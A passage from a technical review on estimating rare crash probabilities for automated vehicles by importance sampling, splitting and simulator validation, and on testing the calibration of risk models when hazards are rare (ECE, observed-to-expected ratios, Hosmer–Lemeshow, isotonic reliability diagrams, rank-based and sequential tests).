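|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
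| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

With 100,000 runs per method, importance sampling was more precise than plain sampling for the rarest events but not for the most common ones. The comparison also excludes the 500,000 runs (100 batches of 5,000) used to find $Q$. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the standard error at the lowest threshold would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of importance sampling.

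The method did better on the camera-based system, where finding $Q$ took only 20,000 runs. After another 50,000 runs, the estimate at the lowest threshold was 59 ± 18 per million. Plain sampling with 70,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 29 per million. The gains are modest for events that happen once in 10,000 or 100,000 runs, but they should grow as the event becomes rarer.

### Splitting

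Splitting reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the idea to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. If $f(X)$ is the lowest TTC in a run and $L_1>L_2>\dots>L_K$ are ever stricter thresholds, with $L_0$ infinite, then

$$P\big(f(X)<L_K\big)=\prod_{k=1}^K P\big(f(X)<L_k\mid f(X)<L_{k-1}\big)$$

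An event with a probability of one in a million becomes six steps with a probability of one in ten each. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run $N$ simulations from the base distribution and sort them by their lowest TTC.
2. Set the first threshold so that a chosen share, say the most dangerous tenth, falls below it.
3. Discard the other runs and replace them with copies of the dangerous ones.
4. Change the copies slightly at random and run them again. Keep a change only if the run stays below the threshold, and accept changes at a rate that preserves the proportions of the base distribution.
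5. Repeat with a stricter threshold until it reaches the level that counts as a failure, then multiply the shares together.

If the runs at each step were independent, achieving a 10% relative error would take 5,400 runs per step, or about 32,000 in total. The actual number is higher because copies of the same run resemble each other, and step 4 may need several reruns per copy.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used splitting to estimate how often OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, fails in simulated motorway traffic with varying weather. A run counted as a failure if the time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so failures include some near misses. About 1 run in 10,000 failed, or one failure per 1,250 miles at the simulated speeds.

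For events this rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten, but plain sampling was more efficient for probabilities above about 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found and used it for importance sampling. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100, even when they gave plain sampling as many runs as both stages together.

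The failures also suggested what to repair. In some, direct sunlight blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner didn't respond cautiously, and OpenPilot accelerated into the car.

In another version of splitting, the algorithm copies a run partway through. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies it to two self-driving cars that move into the same lane from opposite sides. Whenever a run reaches the next level of danger, the algorithm saves its state. It then copies the saved states as equally as possible and continues each copy with new random events. If 130 of 1,000 runs reach a level, the algorithm makes seven copies of each saved state and one more copy of 90 chosen at random. This avoids rerunning the harmless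 beginning, but the simulator has to be able to resume from a saved state. If no run reaches the next level, the estimate is zero.

In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners say they already use techniques like splitting in their own tests but find them hard to apply to scenarios with many variables. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two learned search methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain sampling found none. A list of failures helps engineers fix the software, but estimating a crash rate from it requires a correct weight for each failure.

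### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

*TeraSim*, the simulator behind the Autoware crash rate, adds dangerous behaviours to ordinary traffic. Each behaviour has a trigger, an action and a probability. For example, when a simulated driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle that is at least 5 metres per second slower, the driver may, with a small probability, fail to brake. A reinforcement learning algorithm raises these probabilities when they are likely to matter, and weighting corrects for the change. The developers say that this speeds up crash rate estimation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

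The Autoware estimate of 0.00416 crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles, comes from about 6,000 episodes, which took 936 hours of computing on several machines. It was reported without a confidence interval. The planner received the true positions of all surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

At one crash per 240 miles, plain sampling would need only 24,000 simulated miles to estimate the crash rate with a relative error of 10%. It would need about 54 million miles for a car that crashes as rarely as a human driver. The Autoware result therefore does not show how well the method works for a car that crashes rarely enough to need the acceleration.

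Autoware's simulated crash rate was 2,000 times the human rate, but Autoware did not necessarily cause all of those crashes. In the developers' example, another car cut in, Autoware braked to a stop and then pulled away very slowly, and the car behind ran into it. How often this happens depends on the probability that the simulated driver behind fails to react, which the developers set from crash statistics for human drivers.

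### Missing a failure region

Importance sampling and splitting can both produce estimates that look precise but are far too low. Suppose a truck is pushed out of its lane when the crosswind $X$, which follows a standard normal distribution, satisfies $X\ge5$ or $X\le-4$. The total probability is 32 per million, nearly all from $X\le-4$. A search algorithm finds the failures at $X\ge5$ first and centres the sampling distribution $Q$ there, with the same spread as $X$.

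About half of the runs now fail, but a wind below −4 occurs only about once in $10^{19}$ runs. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is 0.29 per million with a standard error of about 2.4%, but the true probability is more than 100 times higher. The formula is still correct on average, but only because the rare run with a wind below −4 would have an enormous weight.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result. When a sampler of this kind misses a failure region, its true relative error grows exponentially as failures become rarer, while the error calculated from the runs stays small. They also tested several methods on an artificial problem with two failure regions. A simple cross-entropy method found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, mostly with a reported relative error below 5%. Splitting gave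 estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy method that allowed for two regions did well, but developers do not usually know how many failure regions there are.

A sampler can produce many crashes and still estimate the crash probability badly. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car that must brake when the car ahead stops. One sampler made the car's obstacle detector fail half the time at every distance. With it, 77 of 100 runs crashed, and the estimated crash probability was $2.6\times10^{-48}$ with a standard error of 18%. A sampler that learned to make the detector fail mainly at close range gave an estimate of $5\times10^{-15}$, which is 33 orders of magnitude higher.

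Both samplers found crashes, but the first sampler's were extremely unlikely because they included many long-range detection failures that weren't needed to cause a crash. It rarely found the more likely crashes, in which the detector fails only when the failure contributes to the crash. The second sampler's estimate is more believable but still rough, with a standard error of 76%. Plain sampling can't be used to check it, since 10,000 runs produced no crashes.

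O'Kelly and colleagues' results may show a milder form of the problem. At seven of the eight thresholds they report for the two driving systems, importance sampling gave a lower estimate than the largest plain sample, and at two of those seven the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. Neighbouring thresholds share the same runs, so this is weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be, and chance could explain it.

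One safeguard is to draw half of the runs from the base distribution and include them in the formula for $Q$. No weight can then exceed 2, so no single run can dominate the estimate. But in the truck example, 5,000 runs from the base distribution would have only a 15% chance of including one of the missed failures. A developer should also repeat the search from different starting points and compare the kinds of crash it finds.

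### Upper bounds

Underestimating crash risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, so Arief and colleagues calculate an upper bound. They assume that if a situation leads to a crash, every more extreme one does too, which means that any situation milder than a safe one is also safe. For example, if the car avoids a crash when the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the sensors detect it one second late, it will also avoid one when the braking is gentler and the delay shorter.

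The method first runs a batch of simulations and marks as safe any situation milder than one that ended safely. It treats all other situations as a crash region, including those that nobody has tested. A neural network simplifies the boundary, but only in ways that enlarge the region. The method then finds the most likely point in each part of the region and centres some of the importance sampling there, so it misses no part. Because the region contains every real crash, its probability is an upper bound on the crash probability, apart from a sampling error that the developer can make small.

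In a test where a car followed a human driver for 60 seconds, the method needed about 1,000 runs to determine whether the crash probability was below $10^{-8}$. Arief and colleagues estimate that this took 400 seconds of computing and that plain sampling would have taken 3.7 months. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) adds a lower bound by counting only situations at least as extreme as an observed crash, which gives an interval for the crash probability.

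The bound depends on an assumption that suits car-following but fails in many other situations. For example, a pedestrian who walks faster may reach the car's path just in time to be hit, while one who walks even faster gets across before the car arrives. The method also assumes normally distributed random inputs, and it was tested on a car that followed a simple rule instead of a neural network.

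### Errors that remain after any number of runs

Everything so far concerns how well a developer can estimate the crash probability within the simulation. The total error has two parts:

$$\hat p-p_{\text{road}}=\underbrace{(\hat p-p_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{(p_{\text{sim}}-p_{\text{road}})}_{\text{model error}}$$

Running more simulations reduces the sampling error but not the model error. If simulated drivers cut in twice as often as real ones, and all crashes come from cut-ins, the estimate will converge to twice the true crash rate. A confidence interval computed from the simulation accounts only for the sampling error.

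Sensor simulation is one source of model error. Norden and colleagues could not simulate the radar that most cars with OpenPilot had, so their estimate may include crashes that the radar would have prevented. Innes and Ramamoorthy avoid simulated images. They ran a detector on real photographs and trained a small model to predict how often the detector misses a vehicle, given the vehicle's type, position, angle and visibility. Their simulation uses the predicted miss rate to determine at random whether the car ahead is detected.

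That makes the crash estimate depend on another learned probability, which they assume, without testing, is well calibrated. Small errors in this probability multiply, so if a crash requires 20 misses in a row and the model puts the chance of each at 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimated crash probability is $0.9^{20}=0.12$ times the correct value, or about eight times too low.

A worse problem is that the simulation draws each miss independently. Innes and Ramamoorthy calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would miss an obstacle in 20 images in a row with a probability of $10^{-40}$. But glare that hides a car in one image usually hides it in the next. If 1 miss in 1,000 came from glare that lasted a full second, the probability of 20 misses in a row would be about $10^{-5}$. Their estimated crash probability of $5\times10^{-15}$ is therefore probably far too low for a real car, even if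 their sampling was accurate.

Simulated people also cause errors when they behave unlike real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo et al., 2026) compared simulated crashes with reconstructions of real ones. Drivers in the real crashes increasingly braked in the last four seconds, whereas the other vehicles in two earlier crash generators mostly kept accelerating towards the car under test. A crash rate based on such traffic would include many collisions that a real driver would have prevented.

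### Checking a simulated rate against the road

The easiest way to check the simulator is to compare its near misses with those on the road, because near misses are common enough to count. The developer runs the same software in both settings and counts how often time to collision (TTC) falls below 1.5 seconds, 1 second and 0.5 seconds per thousand miles. The counts should agree at each threshold and for each kind of encounter, since the totals can match even if the simulator produces too many rear-end conflicts and too few at junctions. O'Kelly and colleagues relied on a partial check of this kind, in which earlier researchers compared the same type of driver model with recorded traffic and found its speeds, TTC values and rates of hard braking realistic. That result supports the realism of the simulated human drivers, but not of the automated car's simulated behaviour.

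Peng and colleagues compared simulated crashes with real ones. Crashes from their own generator, CrashSim, were closer to real crashes than those from the two earlier generators in braking, reaction times, points of impact and the mix of crash types. Some of this agreement results from CrashSim's use of real crash records and crash-type statistics as a guide. CrashSim also produces crashes deliberately, so the agreement is not evidence about how often crashes happen.

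*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) distinguishes two ways to check a sensor simulation. One compares the simulated conditions with real ones, such as the statistics of the rain. The other compares the results, such as whether a detector misses as many cars in simulated rain as in real rain. The second check matters more for estimating a crash rate, because simulated rain that looks wrong doesn't distort the estimate if it causes the same errors as real rain.

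Developers can also repeat simulated tests on a closed track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports eight track runs of two tests that the car had failed in simulation. The car broke the safety rule in five runs and hit the dummy pedestrian in one. Of the runs predicted to be safe or marginally safe, 93% were. But in one test that was safe in simulation, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian on the track and 5.85 metres in the simulator. Track tests can confirm that a particular failure is real, but they can't measure how often it occurs on the road.

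A stronger check is whether the simulator reproduces a known crash rate that its developers did not use to tune it. TeraSim does not meet this condition, because its developers adjust the dangerous behaviour until the overall accident rate matches real statistics. Norden and colleagues had no crash rate for OpenPilot and could only cite how often human drivers take over from automated systems. They consider this a poor comparison because every company counts takeovers differently.

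The Leeds junction study made an independent comparison, though for human traffic. Extrapolating from near misses gave a crash estimate of the right order of magnitude, but counting simulated crashes directly gave one that was far too high. A simulator's crashes can therefore be completely unrealistic even when its near misses are roughly realistic.

The most convincing way to check a simulated crash rate is to use it to forecast crashes. The developer fixes the simulator and the software version, publishes the expected number of crashes for the next period, and then compares it with the actual number. None of the simulation studies described here did this. Waymo may be able to, since *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company runs a given software version on recorded drives to estimate its collision rate, and Waymo's fleet now covers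 enough miles to compare the estimate with actual crashes.

Even then, a single forecast is a weak test. If the simulation predicts 10 crashes over the next 10 million miles, any count from 4 to 17 would be consistent with that prediction at the 95% level. If the true rate were 50% higher than predicted, the fleet would have more than 17 crashes only about a quarter of the time.

A simulator's validation also has to match how its crash probabilities will be used. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), guidelines from the UN's vehicle regulation body recommend comparing simulated with physical tests and justifying any claim that goes beyond the scenarios compared. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, allows perfect perception in some of its virtual tests, so passing them does not show that the car perceives well. Similarly, validating a simulator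 on dry motorways with perfect perception gives a developer no basis for using its crash probabilities on wet city streets.

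## Testing calibration when events are rare

A tester can compare a risk model's predictions with what happened on the road or in a simulator. Most of the tools for this come from machine learning and medicine, where events are fairly common. Several fail when only 1 scene in 100,000 is hazardous.

### How expected calibration error misleads

The most widely used measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into groups called bins, often ten of equal width: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, with average prediction $\bar p_b$ and observed frequency $\bar y_b$, then

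$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar y_b-\bar p_b\rvert$$

The invented log has 100 hazards in 10 million scenes. A model that gives every scene a risk of zero is off by the base rate, so its ECE is 0.00001. A model that halves every risk has an ECE of 0.000005. Both scores look much better than the 0.008 to 0.108 that Liu measured for untreated models on five public datasets, even though the first model predicts that hazards never happen.

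ECE measures absolute gaps, which are always small between small probabilities. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, point out that predicting 0.0001 when the true frequency is 0.01 produces a smaller gap than predicting 0.49 when it is 0.50, although the first prediction is wrong by a factor of 100. In one of their simulations, a model that had learned an event frequency of 1% was tested on data with no events at all, and its ECE was 0.0094. A well-calibrated model for events that happened half the time had a worse ECE of 0.0138.

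Equal-width bins can also hide errors. Every prediction in the invented log falls in the bin from 0 to 0.1, where errors in opposite directions cancel. The model that assigns 5 or 55 per million is wrong at both scores, but its ECE is exactly 0. With a separate bin for each score, its ECE is 0.000007. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) describes both the crowding of predictions and the cancellation of errors in image classifiers, and proposes bins that hold equal numbers of predictions.

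Using many such bins creates a different error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives all scenes roughly the same risk, and the tester uses 100 bins, each with one expected hazard. Chance alone then produces an average ECE of 0.0000074, which is higher than the halving model's ECE with a single bin.

The Brier score and log loss barely change either. Predicting 5 per million for every scene instead of the correct 10 per million worsens the Brier score by 2.5 parts in a million and the log loss by 1.5%. But a small change in an average over 10 million scenes can still be strong evidence. The halved forecast would have had the better Brier score if the log contained fewer than 75 hazards. It contains 100, and a count of that size has a standard deviation of about 10, so the result is 2.5 standard deviations above 75.

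With log loss, the total over all scenes is more informative than the average. The halved forecast's total is 19.3 higher, so the recorded outcomes are $e^{19.3}$ (about 240 million) times less probable under the halved rate than under the correct one.

### Observed and expected hazards

A simple first test is to compare the number of hazards that occurred, $O$, with the expected number, $E=\sum_i p_i$, which is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities. The observed-to-expected ratio, $O/E$, should be 1, and a ratio above 1 means that the model understates the risk.

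When each of many scenes has a small, independent chance of a hazard, the total count follows a Poisson distribution, which gives an exact 95% interval for the true mean. If $O$ hazards are observed, the lower end $L$ is the mean at which a count of $O$ or more has a 2.5% probability, and the upper end $U$ is the mean at which a count of $O$ or fewer has a 2.5% probability. For 100 hazards, the interval runs from 81 to 122. The halving model predicted 50, so the ratio of observed to predicted hazards is 2.0, with an interval from about 1.6 to 2.4. If the model's predictions were right, the chance of seeing 100 or more hazards would be about 1 in 3 billion.

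The interval assumes that the model was fixed before the test data were collected. A logistic regression with a constant term always has a ratio of exactly 1 on its own training data, so a ratio computed there can't test calibration. The ratio also doesn't detect errors that cancel out in the total, which is why the 5-or-55 model scores 1.0.

A ratio near 1 is good evidence only if the interval is narrow. With 100 hazards observed and 100 expected, the interval runs from 0.81 to 1.22, so the tester can say the total is roughly right. With one observed and one expected, the ratio is also 1.0, but the interval runs from 0.03 to 5.6.

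### How many events a test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects an error of a given size. To calculate it here, the tester finds the lowest count that would have less than a 5% chance of being reached if the model were right, then calculates the probability of reaching that count under the true risk.

If a model correctly predicts an average of 10 events, the probability of 16 or more is 4.9%, so the tester rejects the model at 16. If the true risk is twice the prediction, the expected count is 20, and the fleet will record 16 or more events about 84% of the time. With one predicted event, the tester rejects the model only at 4 or more events, which happens just 14% of the time when the true mean is 2.

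| Events predicted | Reject at | Chance of rejecting a correct model | Chance of detecting a true risk 1.5 times the prediction | Chance of detecting a true risk twice the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 7% | 14% |
| 3 | 7 | 3.4% | 17% | 39% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 22% | 54% |
| 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 43% | 84% |
| 20 | 29 | 3.4% | 60% | 97% |

The table omits the number of scenes because power depends almost entirely on the number of predicted events. At the human rate of two crashes per million miles, a fleet must drive five million miles to reach 10 predicted crashes.

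Overstated risks are even harder to detect in a small sample. If a correct model predicts one event, there is still a 37% chance that none occurs. Seeing no events is evidence against the model at the 5% level only if it predicted at least three.

Testing the model on near misses gives more events, but it doesn't check the factor that converts near-miss probabilities into crash probabilities.

### Reliability diagrams for tiny probabilities

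The tester can find errors that cancel in the total by plotting observed frequency against predicted probability. On ordinary axes, all the scenes in the invented log would fall in the bottom left corner. Logarithmic axes give the range from 1 to 10 per million as much space as the range from 10 to 100 per million, and the diagonal still marks perfect calibration. The halving model's points lie along a line parallel to the diagonal, a factor of two above it.

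Each point needs a Poisson interval. A bin without hazards has an observed rate of zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot show, but the tester can plot the interval's upper limit, 3.7 hazards divided by the number of scenes in the bin.

Giving each bin the same number of predicted events works better than giving each the same number of scenes. Suppose the riskiest tenth of the scenes accounts for 90 of the 100 predicted hazards. If ten bins held equal numbers of scenes, nine of them would share the other 10 predicted hazards, about one each, which the power table shows is too few to reveal much. The tester can instead sort the scenes by score, add up the predicted probabilities and close a bin whenever the total reaches 10. The tester then has about an 84% chance of detecting a twofold understatement of risk in each of the ten bins. The lowest bin may still cover a very wide range of scores,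 and errors within it can cancel.

The tester must still choose the number of bins. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) shows that calculating ECE amounts to fitting a curve to the test data, with a separate line of slope 1 in each bin. The tester can therefore choose the number of bins by cross-validation, fitting the curve to part of the data with each candidate number and keeping the number that best predicts the rest. The paper compares fits by squared error, although log loss suits rare events better. It also fits curves on log-odds axes, which are almost the same as logarithmic axes near zero.

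Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, let the data choose the bins. They illustrate the need with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, where using 9, 10 or 11 bins gives drastically different diagrams. Their method, CORP, assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. It works as follows:

1. Sort the scenes by score and treat each distinct score as its own bin.
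2. Wherever a bin has a higher observed frequency than the next one up, merge the two.
3. Repeat until the frequencies rise from left to right.

Statisticians call this isotonic regression. CORP also separates a model's average score, such as its log loss, into three parts:

$$\bar S=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that is always equal to the base rate. Discrimination is the improvement over that forecast after isotonic regression has corrected the model's probabilities, and miscalibration is the extra loss from leaving them uncorrected. The 5-or-55 model's total log loss on the logged data is 1,272.6. Uncertainty contributes 1,251.3, miscalibration adds 25.8, and discrimination subtracts 4.4. Miscalibration therefore adds about six times as much loss as discrimination removes.

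When events are rare, CORP's estimates are unreliable at the ends of the diagram. Every scene that scores below the lowest-scoring hazard gets an estimated frequency of zero, however many hazards the model predicts there. If the highest-scoring scene is a hazard, its estimated frequency is 1. The tester should therefore also plot uncertainty bands. Dimitriadis and colleagues offer one kind around the diagonal, which shows how far a calibrated model's curve would deviate by chance, and another around the estimated curve. Both assume that the scenes are independent or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

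If the curve stays inside the first kind of band, the tester has only failed to show that the model is miscalibrated. To show that the model is calibrated to within some tolerance, the tester can instead assume that it is miscalibrated by more than that amount until the data rule this out. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) provides bands for such a test, with guaranteed coverage at any sample size. With few hazards the bands will be wide, and the tester will rightly not certify the model.

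### Tests that reduce the diagram to one number

Spiegelhalter's test asks whether the Brier score is worse than it should be if the predictions are right. A calibrated prediction $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$, and the difference between the actual and expected error simplifies to $(y-p)(1-2p)$. Adding this up over all scenes and dividing by its standard deviation gives

$$z=\frac{\sum_i(y_i-p_i)(1-2p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(1-2p_i)^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

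For a calibrated model, $z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution if scenes are independent and the model predicts enough events. When every $p$ is tiny, $1-2p$ and $1-p$ are nearly 1, so the formula reduces to $(O-E)/\sqrt E$. For rare events, Spiegelhalter's test is therefore a less exact version of the observed-to-expected comparison, and it misses the same errors.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test compares counts within bins. If bin $k$ has $o_{1k}$ hazards and $o_{0k}$ ordinary scenes, and the model expected $e_{1k}$ and $e_{0k}$, the statistic is

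$$C=\sum_{k=1}^{g}\left[\frac{(o_{1k}-e_{1k})^2}{e_{1k}}+\frac{(o_{0k}-e_{0k})^2}{e_{0k}}\right]$$

$C$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with $g$ degrees of freedom for $g$ bins of fresh data and $g-2$ for the training data. Ordinary scenes contribute almost nothing to $C$ because $e_{0k}$ is in the millions.

The table applies these tests to four models of the invented log, with one Hosmer–Lemeshow bin for each score.

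| Risk assigned to scenes | Observed / expected | Spiegelhalter's $z$ | Hosmer–Lemeshow $C$ | Observed / expected at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per million for all | 2.0 | 7.1 | 50 | 6.0 |
| 5 or 55 per million | 1.0 | 0.0 | 49 | 3.0 |
| 10 per million for all | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 5 per million by day, 30 by night | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Only the Hosmer–Lemeshow test detects the 5-or-55 model's error at each score. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model were calibrated, is about 2 in 100 billion. No test that uses only scores and outcomes can detect the third model's nighttime error.

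The chi-square approximation needs several expected hazards in every bin. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, explains that the approximation relies on counts large enough to be roughly normally distributed. If a bin expects 0.1 hazards and gets one, the bin adds 8.1 to $C$. Under the chi-square distribution for a single bin, a value at least that high has a probability of 0.4%, but the true chance of at least one hazard is nearly 10%. The tester can avoid the approximation by simulating thousands of sets of outcomes from the model's probabilities, calculating $C$ for each, and counting how often it exceeds the value from the real data.

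The result also depends on the choice of bins. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022) tested predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan with 80 reasonable ways of choosing the bins. For a single set of predictions, the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have made the predictions pass or fail by choosing the bins. A tester should fix the bins before looking at the outcomes.

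Ebrahim compared about 30 tests and recommends using several of the more powerful ones together with a calibration plot. Ebrahim calls data "sparse" when nearly every example has its own combination of inputs. A risk model's data are sparse in this sense, and they also contain few events.

Matsubara and colleagues keep the bins but replace ECE's absolute gap with a test. For each prediction, they use a binomial test at the 5% level to check whether the outcomes in its bin are compatible with the predicted probability. The test-based calibration error (TCE) is the percentage of predictions that fail. In the simulation where ECE was only 0.0094, TCE was 95.5%. The well-calibrated model for common events had a higher ECE but a TCE of 7.3%.

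A low base rate therefore doesn't by itself make TCE low, but TCE depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the error. On the full invented log, the halving model's TCE is 100%. On a log one-hundredth as long, with 0.5 hazards predicted and one observed, every prediction passes the test and the TCE is 0%, although the model is just as wrong.

TCE can also be high for a well-calibrated model if a bin covers too wide a range. Take the model that correctly assigns 5 per million by day and 30 by night, and suppose all its scenes were in one bin. The overall hazard rate is 10 per million, so both predictions would fail the test and the TCE would be 100%. Matsubara and colleagues limit each bin to between 5% and 20% of the examples, but in driving data the top 5% of scores may span several powers of ten.

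### Comparing neighbours in the ranking

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, do away with bins. They sort the $n$ scenes by predicted probability, so that $p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_n$, and multiply each scene's error by that of the next scene:

$$\text{rankECE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-p_i)(y_{i+1}-p_{i+1})$$

Neighbouring scenes have almost the same score, so they should have almost the same true hazard frequency. If the model is calibrated, the errors of two neighbouring scenes are independent and average zero, so their product also averages zero. If hazards are more common than predicted around some score, both errors are positive on average, and so is their product. The product is also positive on average if hazards are less common than predicted, because both errors are then negative on average.

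Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value of this measure is zero only for a calibrated model, and that it never exceeds the true squared calibration error. It falls short by very little unless the true frequency jumps up and down as the score changes. Some such condition is unavoidable, because no method can estimate the calibration error accurately for every possible distribution, however much data it has. For a test at the 5% level, they reject calibration if

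$$\frac{\sqrt n\;\text{rankECE}}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^2}}>1.645$$

In tests on four language models that judged whether product reviews were positive, with samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews, the measure came closer to the reference value of the calibration error than the binned estimates did. A binned estimate that used one bin for every 20 reviews was too high even in the largest samples.

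Positive reviews are common, but the method loses nearly all its power when events are as rare as crashes. A product is large only if two hazards are neighbours in the ranking. If 100 hazards are scattered at random among 10 million similar scores, the chance that at least two are neighbours is about 1 in 1,000. The ranking test would therefore pass the halving model in about 999 of 1,000 such logs, while the observed-to-expected ratio decisively rejects it. When two hazards are neighbours, the test rejects even a calibrated model. Chatterjee and Barber also give a stricter version that is valid at any sample size, but it would need about three pairs of neighbouring hazards to reject a model on this log.

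The amount of data needed to detect a halved risk grows with the inverse square of the base rate. For an even chance of detection, the method needs about 100 billion scenes when 1 in 100,000 contains a hazard, but only about 100,000 scenes when 1 in 100 does, so it could suit common near misses. It also works better when the model ranks scenes well by risk, because the hazards then cluster near the top of the ranking.

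### Frames from the same encounter

All the tests so far assume that scenes are independent. This is nearly true of the invented log, whose scenes do not overlap, but many risk models make a new prediction for every video frame. At 10 frames a second with a three-second horizon, a single crash produces 30 positive examples, which together provide about as much evidence as one because they all come from the same event.

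Suppose a test set contains 10 crashes, which produce 300 positive frames, and the model predicted 150. The ratio of observed to predicted events is 2.0 whether the tester counts frames or crashes, because overlap inflates both numbers equally. If the tester treats the frames as independent, the 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 2.2, and the model looks clearly wrong. Treating only the 10 crashes as independent gives an interval from 0.96 to 3.7, which includes 1.

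The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can allow for this if the tester resamples whole encounters or trips instead of frames:

1. Group the frames by trip, including all the trips without a hazard.
2. Draw trips at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Keep every frame of each trip, and count a trip twice if it comes up twice.
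3. Calculate the observed-to-expected ratio for the new sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

The same procedure gives uncertainty bands for a reliability diagram. The groups should be large enough that linked outcomes fall in the same group. Resampling by encounter accounts for overlapping frames, but not for a dirty sensor that causes two near misses on the same trip. If one badly marked junction causes crashes on many trips, the tester should resample by location.

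The bootstrap is unreliable with only a few crashes because it can only resample the crashes that were observed. If there were no crashes, its interval runs from 0 to 0, while the exact Poisson upper limit is 3.7 crashes. For very small counts, keeping only non-overlapping scenes, counting each crash once and using the Poisson interval is better.

### Testing condition by condition

Testing each condition separately shows that the model assigning 10 per million to every scene is miscalibrated. Its observed-to-expected ratio is 3.0 at night (interval 2.3 to 3.9) and 0.5 by day (interval 0.36 to 0.68).

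Testing many conditions raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester checks 20 conditions at the 5% level and the model is right in all of them, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one test will reject it, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The tester then checks each condition at the 0.25% level, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the conditions overlap, as night and rain do.

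The correction makes real errors harder to detect. With 10 predicted events in a condition, the number of observed events needed for rejection rises from 16 to 21, and the chance of detecting a true risk twice the predicted one falls from 84% to 44%. Matsubara and colleagues don't apply the correction in TCE because they report the percentage of failed tests and expect about 5% to fail by chance. Omitting it is reasonable for a summary, but a tester can't tell from the percentage which failures reflect real errors.

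For safety, failing to notice that a model understates risk usually matters more than a false alarm. A tester can therefore screen all the conditions at the 5% level and retest only the flagged ones on new data. If the model is right in all 20 conditions, the screen flags about one on average, and that one will usually pass the second test. The retest needs new data because the original data would reproduce the same chance result.

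No procedure can compensate for a list of conditions that is too long. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so 100 predicted hazards average about 0.1 per combination. If the model is correct, a combination with 0.1 predicted hazards still has about a 10% chance of at least one hazard, so observing one there would not be enough to reject the model, even without a correction for multiple testing. It is better to choose a few broad conditions in advance, each with at least 10 predicted events.

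### Checking while the fleet drives

A company with cars on the road will check its model every week rather than wait for one final test. An ordinary test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the company looks at the data once, but every further look adds to that chance. With a normally distributed statistic and 10 equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If the checks continue indefinitely, a correct model will eventually fail one.

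Henzi and colleagues use a different kind of evidence, the e-value, which is easiest to understand as a bet. A sceptic starts with one unit of money. Before each outcome, the sceptic names an alternative probability $q_i$ to set against the model's $p_i$. The outcome multiplies the sceptic's money by

$$\frac{q_i}{p_i}\ \text{ after a hazard},\qquad \frac{1-q_i}{1-p_i}\ \text{ after an ordinary scene}$$

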